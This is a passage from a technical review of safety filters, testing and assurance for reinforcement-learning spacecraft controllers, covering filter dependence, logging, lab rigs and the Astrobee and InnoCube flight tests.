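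The filter also affects proofs about the policy. A certificate whose value falls at every step under the policy's own commands may rise at a step where the filter acts, so it no longer guarantees arrival. A polynomial expansion of the flight fails where the filter starts to act, because the command has a kink there.

Changing the filter's settings also creates a new controller. The STARS team designed an interface that lets operators reorder the constraints' priorities, change their limits and turn them off during a mission. Turning each of the fourteen constraints on or off gives 16,384 combinations, without counting changes to priorities or limits. An approval should therefore specify the settings it covers.

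### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A policy that trains with a filter never experiences the collisions that the filter prevents, so it may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study by training 880 agents on a pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions, with several kinds of filter. They used ten seeds for each set-up and ran each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The docking filter enforced speed limits, and some agents lost 0.001 in reward for each step in which it intervened.

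The table gives success rates for docking agents trained with PPO and an implicit switch.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, agents trained without the penalty docked in 92 per cent of flights with the filter and 34 per cent without it. The penalty narrowed this gap but didn't close it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty flew equally well with and without the filter. How much agents depended on the filter also varied between seeds. On the pendulum, no agent came to depend on it.

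The third row suggests that the filter itself failed. The agents in that row had an average total reward of −33 with the filter on. Under the published reward formula, only the penalty for excessive speed could produce such a low total, so the deputies apparently flew too fast for much of the time.

Across the study, the most reliable method was to train without a filter and penalise violations directly. If training itself has to be safe, as it would on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. Among the filters, switches with an explicit safe set worked best because they act at the last moment and leave the agent more freedom to explore. The size of the penalty may also matter, but the study fixed it at 0.001 per step. At that rate, intervention throughout a full 1,000-step flight is penalised no more than a single crash.

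A later study, *Learning When to Act* (2026), seems to point the other way. Removing the filter and its penalty made learned controllers worse on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor, and one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed tripled. But the experiment removed both at once, so the controllers may have done worse because of poorer training, the loss of the filter's help in flight, or both.

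Other designs avoid this problem. Yang and Ben-Larbi added their filter only after training, so their policy could not learn to depend on it. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same barrier constraints to the example flights, the training loss and the finished controller, so the network learns to respect the limits the filter will later enforce.

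### What to log

An assessor should record three things about the filter in every test flight.

- **How often it acts.** Record the share of commands changed and the share of flights with at least one change. Stephenson and colleagues' filter acted in 5.6 per cent of its checks, but it checked only before burns, hundreds or thousands of seconds apart. The same percentage of 10-second steps would mean far more interventions.
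- **Where it acts.** Record the state and the constraint responsible. Interventions concentrated in one part of the starting region point to a gap in training.
- **How strongly it acts.** Add up the difference between the requested and delivered commands as a delta-v, $\sum \lVert u_{act} - u_{des} \rVert\,\Delta t / m$, and compare it with the flight's total. A filter that supplies half the delta-v is doing much of the flying.

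The assessor should then repeat the flights with the filter off, using the same starts and the same random disturbances. The policy's failure rate in these flights shows how much safety depends on the filter. Suppose the filter has a fault in one flight out of 1,000. If the policy alone enters the keep-out zone in 33 per cent of flights, about one flight in 3,000 ends in a violation. If it enters in 0.2 per cent, one flight in 500,000 does.

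This arithmetic assumes that the two failures are independent. They often aren't, because the policy and the filter usually receive the same measurements.

### Wrong estimates, conflicts and unfinished tasks

The filter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* needs the exact position and velocity of every other deputy. The study assumes these are available, but real estimates contain errors. In the worked example, suppose the deputy is closing 5 cm/s faster than measured. When its measured speed is at the 0.63 m/s limit, it needs 23.3 m to stop but has only 20 m. A 2 m error in position could also leave it 2 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

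Engineers can allow for both errors by tightening the speed limit. If the distance could be wrong by $e_d$ and the speed by $e_v$, the measured closing speed must stay below $\sqrt{2a_{max}(d - e_d)} - e_v$, which is 0.55 m/s here. This works only if the actual errors stay within $e_d$ and $e_v$. Thruster faults also invalidate the speed limit, because halving $a_{max}$ doubles the stopping distance to 40 m.

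If the target manoeuvres, its acceleration is another unknown, and the filter in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) relies on an estimate of it. In that study, the filter is an extra layer of defence, and the main safety guarantees come from a controller that plans ahead.

Conflicts become more likely as the list of constraints grows. For example, turning a hot panel away from the Sun may point the sensor at it. Slack variables resolve such conflicts by relaxing whichever constraint adds the least penalty. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding which failure is most acceptable, and the mission's engineers should do this deliberately. Dunlap and colleagues gave every constraint except collision the same weight, although the constraints have different units, which makes it hard to predict the order in which they will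 be relaxed.

*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses separate filters for position, attitude and a robot arm that grasps a tumbling target. The constraints come from ESA's guidelines for close-proximity operations. Each filter treats as fixed the commands that earlier filters have approved, which keeps each problem small. The system remained safe in Monte Carlo simulations at various tumbling rates, but in principle an earlier filter could leave a later one with no acceptable command.

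A filter of this kind enforces safety properties but not liveness properties, such as eventually completing the inspection. If the policy keeps pushing the deputy straight at the chief and the filter keeps cancelling the push, the deputy will hover at the edge of the keep-out zone until time runs out, obeying every limit but inspecting only one side. In the multi-spacecraft study, a lone deputy with the filter completed only about 90 per cent of its inspections. The filter is supposed to prevent collisions and departures, so the other flights presumably ran out of time or finished on a path that would have hit the chief within the next orbit. The filter could not rule out such a path because it checked only 500 seconds ahead. Task completion therefore needs its own requirement and its own monitor, for example one that alerts the operator when the filter keeps acting but coverage has stopped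 rising.

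## Testing on hardware and in orbit

All the methods above, including the filter, rely on a model of the spacecraft, and the real vehicle may behave differently. A policy may therefore behave differently on the vehicle than in its training simulator, a difference engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. They look for it in stages, each replacing part of the simulation with something real.

| Test | What it adds | What it can reveal |
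|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Independent physics code and the vehicle's own flight software | Reliance on quirks of the training simulator, swapped axes, wrong units |
| Flight processor | Real memory and computing speed | Late commands, rounding errors |
| Air-bearing table, robot arm or drones | Real sensors and, on some rigs, real actuators | Noise, delays, friction, actuator faults |
| Orbit | Weightlessness in every direction, real temperatures and radio contact | Faults that nobody thought to model |

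### Processors and laboratory rigs

Computing speed is rarely an obstacle for small networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports that trained inspection networks and most versions of the safety filter took well under 2 milliseconds per command on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. A controller that issues ten commands per second has 100 milliseconds for each. These results don't cover radiation-hardened processors, which withstand space best but are often a decade or more behind computers on Earth. The filter also runs faster when the policy's commands are already safe, so engineers should time it with a policy whose commands often break the safety limits.

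In a processor test, everything outside the computer is still simulated. Laboratory rigs add real motion, but each restricts it. A vehicle on a flat air-bearing table floats on a thin film of air and can only slide and turn in one plane. On a spherical bearing, it can rotate but not travel.

The same Air Force programme used drones that follow computed orbits, scaled down to fit a room. At first, the inspection controller received simulated data and the drones only displayed the resulting flight. The controller then received the drones' measured positions, which exposed it to real measurement and tracking errors, and it continued its task and stayed within its safety limits. But the orbital motion still came from equations, so the drones would have reproduced any mistake in those equations.

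Hardware tests can reverse a ranking from simulation. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, compared learned controllers with a classical PID controller, which responds to an error, its running total and its rate of change. In a simulated rendezvous, the PID controller ended with an average pointing error of 0.45°, while one of the learned controllers ended with 0.95°. Tammam then built a 10 cm model satellite with three reaction wheels, motor-driven discs that turn a spacecraft when their speed changes. The model sat on a spherical air bearing carried by a robot arm, which reproduced the satellite's travel at a scale of 1 to 100.

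On this rig, two learned controllers reduced the position error from 110 m to under 5 m, in scaled distance, and steadied the model. One of them finished with a yaw error of about 7.5°, although the thesis's summary gives 5° for both. Within 10 m of the target, this controller's thrust commands began to fluctuate rapidly, probably because the sensor noise was large compared with the remaining error. Under the PID controller, the model reached the target area but never stopped tumbling.

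Tammam attributes the tumbling to the sensitivity of classical control to differences between simulation and reality, but the rig may be partly responsible. The thesis gives the wheels a moment of inertia about 33 times as large as their listed masses and dimensions imply. If the control software used that value, the wheels delivered only about 3 per cent of the commanded torque. This would probably harm a gently tuned PID controller more than networks that kept commanding full torque. Gravity may also have contributed. If the centre of mass of a 1 kg model is 0.1 mm from the centre of the bearing, gravity applies a torque of up to 0.001 N m, a disturbance that doesn't exist in orbit.

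The robot arm raises a separate problem. It can't accept a force command $F$, so the software converts it to a velocity,

$$v = \frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the control interval and $m$ the satellite's mass. This is the change in velocity that the force would cause. If the software sends it to the arm as the total velocity, as the formula is printed, the model stops whenever the thrust does. A rig that works this way can't test whether a policy coasts.

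### Training a controller for Astrobee

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and had to fit into less than 1 MB of memory. It receives the robot's velocity, its rotation rate and its errors in position and orientation, and returns a force and a torque. NASA's software still estimated the robot's position and divided the force among the fans.

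The team trained the network with PPO in 10,000 parallel simulations. The reward increased as the robot approached its goal and decreased with the square of its speed. Training followed a curriculum of 22 levels, and each simulated robot moved up a level once it had kept its reward above a threshold for long enough. At the first level, the goal was always in the same place. By the last level, the goal's position varied by up to 1.5 m along each axis, and the robot's mass of 9.1 kg varied by up to 1.5 kg. The team varied the mass because they didn't know whether the real robot would be carrying a payload.

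Stewart and colleagues tested each policy in ten sets of 10,000 simulated runs, counting a run as successful if the robot came within 0.1 m and 20° of its goal. A policy trained without the curriculum succeeded in under 10 per cent of runs, while the policy that later flew, which was trained with it, succeeded in 92 per cent. The flight policy therefore failed about 8 per cent of the time even in the simulator it was trained in. A third policy, trained with much larger changes of mass, succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, but the team tested it only in simulation.

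*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the tests that followed. In a second simulator, which ran NASA's flight software, they compared the learned policy with Astrobee's standard controller on a straight 0.5 m undocking manoeuvre. The learned policy overshot slightly, drifted further sideways and had a significant orientation error, while the standard controller had almost none. On an air-bearing table at NASA's Ames Research Center, the policy also drifted and rotated during a 0.3 m move, but it stayed within the tolerance.

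Chapin and colleagues see robustness to varying conditions as the main reason to use a learned controller, but their results don't yet show an advantage over the standard controller. When Stewart and colleagues changed the simulated robot's mass, the standard controller performed about as well as the learned policies. The team also adjusted the training as ground results came in, so a good ground result partly reflects tuning to that test.

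### Seven minutes on the space station

The flight test lasted about seven minutes and consisted of eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20° one way and 20° back, moved 0.5 m along one axis, and flew to a point in front of the dock. Its first docking attempt failed. It returned to the starting point and docked on the second attempt.

During the failed attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the on-board software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started the second attempt. The station lost its signal to the ground while the robot was docking, so the policy completed the manoeuvre without ground supervision.

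Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect that the station's movement made the robot misjudge its position. If so, the fallback would have been affected too, because the standard controller uses the same position estimate and would have held the robot in the wrong place. But the failure may have had no special cause. If each manoeuvre had the 8 per cent failure rate seen in training simulations, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres would be about 49 per cent. The flight manoeuvres were simpler than the random simulated ones, so their true failure rate may have been lower.

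The tolerances make some of the successes weak evidence. If the 20° limit from the simulations also applied in flight, a robot that ignored a command to turn 20° would have finished right at the limit. In the undocking manoeuvre, the robot stopped short of its 0.5 m target but within the 0.1 m tolerance. Chapin and colleagues plot that manoeuvre against the standard controller's simulated performance, so neither flight paper directly compares the two controllers in orbit.

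### LeLaR on InnoCube

The other controller flew on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller learned to turn the satellite to a given orientation and hold it there, using three reaction wheels.

The policy issues one command per second. Its 39 inputs describe the satellite's attitude error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and surrounding magnetic field, now and one second earlier, together with the last command. The network can infer from the two consecutive states how the satellite responds to a command. Computing each command takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40 MHz processor.

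During training, the team varied anything they expected to get wrong. They changed the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis and added sensor errors based on tests of an engineering model in a vacuum chamber. InnoCube also turned out to be unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. On-board electromagnets (magnetorquers) cancelled most of this effect, and the simulation allowed for an error of up to 25 per cent in the cancellation. That margin proved useful when a planned software update did not go ahead and only one of the two sets of magnetorquers was available. By the paper's figures, this left about 24 per cent of the effect uncancelled on the worst axis.

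Before launch, the team learned that the reaction wheels were unreliable at speeds below 350 rpm in either direction, so they designed a second network that would use the magnetorquers to keep the wheels near 500 rpm. Testing it would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but each pass over the ground station lasted at most 12 minutes. The team therefore tested the wheel network alone, and on 30 October 2025 it turned the satellite to within 1° of the target in 114 seconds.

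It worked well enough that they kept it, even though the wheels would now often run in the speed range that the second network was meant to avoid. They trained it further with new operating limits, including a maximum rotation rate of 20° per second, and flew the new version in December.

### What differed in orbit

Djebko and colleagues report two main sets of manoeuvres, one of seven and one of six. The first manoeuvre in each set began from whatever state the satellite was in. The others began almost at rest, so they are easier to compare with simulations. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error on every axis had stayed below 1° for 15 seconds.

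| Manoeuvres | Time to settle in simulation (s) | Time to settle in orbit (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 120° turn, six times | 36–38 | 44–96 |
| Five different turns | 38–96 | 52–124 |

The repeated turn took an average of 37 seconds in simulation and 69 in orbit. The six turns took almost exactly the same time in the simulator, but in orbit the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest, so a single simulated time would have been a poor guide to how long any one manoeuvre would take.

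The telemetry suggests why. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds and then responded suddenly. The measured speed of another wheel once jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's motion didn't change, so the sensor must have been wrong. Each wheel could also take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, but this affected only the start of an experiment.

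None of these faults was in the training simulator. Djebko and colleagues chose not to add them afterwards because they wanted to show that the policy could handle conditions absent from its training. An assessor should add them, because if the updated simulator then reproduces the range of 44 to 96 seconds, its predictions for other manoeuvres become more credible. The team has published the telemetry needed for this check.

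### The comparison with the standard controller

InnoCube's standard controller calculates a torque from the attitude error and the rotation rate. It flew the same sets of commands as the learned policy, but the first manoeuvre of each set started from a different state.

| | Learned policy | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres that settled within 1° | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Tolerance at which all manoeuvres settled | 1° | 1.8° for the repeated set, 2.0° for the varied set |
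| Largest error after settling at that tolerance | 0.91° | 5.62° |

The learned controller clearly outperformed the standard one, but nobody had tuned the standard controller for high accuracy. The original mission's strictest pointing requirement was 17°. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the standard controller's results for reference, not as a test of which controller is better.

Most of the standard controller's error was in roll, probably because of its settings. Its roll gain, the factor that turns an error into a torque, is a fifth of the gain on the other two axes. For a roll error of 1°, it commands a torque of about 7 millionths of a newton-metre, but the smallest torque a wheel can deliver is 15 millionths, according to the team's simulation model. If the satellite were at rest, the controller would therefore fail to correct any roll error smaller than about 2°, which fits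 the tolerances in the table. The same calculation gives about 0.4° for the other two axes. A higher roll gain might have removed much of the difference between the two controllers.

The learned policy's accuracy of better than 1° is relative to an attitude calculated only by adding up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes. The satellite has no star tracker, and its other sensors could not provide accurate continuous attitude measurements. Before most manoeuvres, the operators set the software's starting attitude to a chosen value rather than measuring it.

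This is a reasonable way to test the controller separately from the attitude sensors, but it doesn't show where the satellite was pointing. Djebko and colleagues call their figures conservative because sensor noise adds to the recorded errors. But a constant gyroscope error doesn't appear in the log, because the controller keeps the calculated attitude on target while the satellite itself slowly turns away. In the vacuum-chamber tests, the roll gyroscope's bias varied with temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.08° per second. Uncorrected, a bias of that size would turn the satellite by 8° in 100 seconds. Calibration in orbit should have removed some of it, but only an external reference could show how much remained.

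### How far the two flights go

Chapin and colleagues claim the first control of a free-flying robot in space by reinforcement learning, and Djebko and colleagues claim the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Both claims hold if read narrowly. The second is true only of satellites, because the Astrobee policy had controlled a robot's orientation in orbit five months earlier. An earlier European project, HOPAS, had planned to test a learned correction to a conventional attitude controller on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but Djebko and colleagues report that the full learned control loop ran only in simulation and on the ground.

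The flights show that a network trained entirely in simulation can control a real vehicle in orbit under supervision, but they are too short to measure how often it fails. The Astrobee policy failed in one of eight manoeuvres, so its true failure rate could be as high as 47 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The InnoCube policy succeeded in all 13 of its manoeuvres, but its failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, and even that figure assumes that six repeats of one turn were independent tests. InnoCube would need about 300 manoeuvres without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. At seven manoeuvres per 15-minute session, that would take 43 sessions, which might be feasible for a satellite already in orbit.

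Neither flight tested whether a learned policy saves fuel by coasting around a target, as it does in simulation. InnoCube's policy controlled only orientation, using wheels that run on electricity instead of propellant. Astrobee flew inside an air-filled cabin, and its manoeuvres were too short for orbital effects to matter. Even without air resistance, a robot released at rest 1 m above the station's centre of mass would drift less than 1 cm in a minute. A test of coasting would require a spacecraft with thrusters to spend most of an orbit near another object.

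### What standards ask of a learned controller

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the common standards for European space projects, issued a machine learning handbook in 2024. ECSS handbooks give guidance, while ECSS standards contain requirements that a customer can write into a contract. Djebko and colleagues applied two of the handbook's proposals to InnoCube.

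One was a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and judge how serious each would be. The main danger was fast rotation, which could strain the satellite's flexible antennas, interrupt communication and reduce solar power. The analysis showed that the controller could cause fast rotation directly. Switching off wheels that were still spinning fast could also cause it, because their momentum would pass to the satellite.

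The other was a Safety Cage, a run time assurance monitor that shuts down the learned controller if the satellite exceeds a set limit. It never had to act during the experiments, which is a good sign for the policy. But unlike Astrobee's fallback, which was needed and worked, the shutdown was not tested in a real emergency on these flights.

The limits should also be checked. The team capped the wheel speeds to restrict how fast the satellite could rotate, and later raised the cap on the roll wheel from 500 to 700 rpm. Based on the published moments of inertia, a satellite starting at rest could reach about 17° per second in roll under the old cap and 24° per second under the new one, which is above the limit of 20° per second. Safety in roll therefore depended on the monitor detecting the rotation in time.

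A shutdown leaves InnoCube tumbling freely until an operator intervenes. This is safe because the solar panels on all four of its long sides generate power even while it tumbles. The same fallback could let a deputy near its chief drift into a collision. A Safety Cage for docking or inspection would therefore need to hand over to a controller that can bring the spacecraft to a safe orbit.

Learned controllers are also poorly suited to conventional software assurance, in which engineers trace code to requirements and show that tests have exercised it. On InnoCube, the code that runs the network is short and general, and the policy's behaviour comes from a 105 kB file of weights. A single command runs almost all of this code, whichever weights are loaded, so high code coverage gives almost no evidence of how the satellite will behave.

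The evidence therefore has to be about the weights. For each network file, engineers should record the simulator version, the ranges of the random variations, the reward, the training seed and that exact file's test results. InnoCube's operators can store several network files on board and switch between them by radio command without changing any code, so each file needs its own approval.
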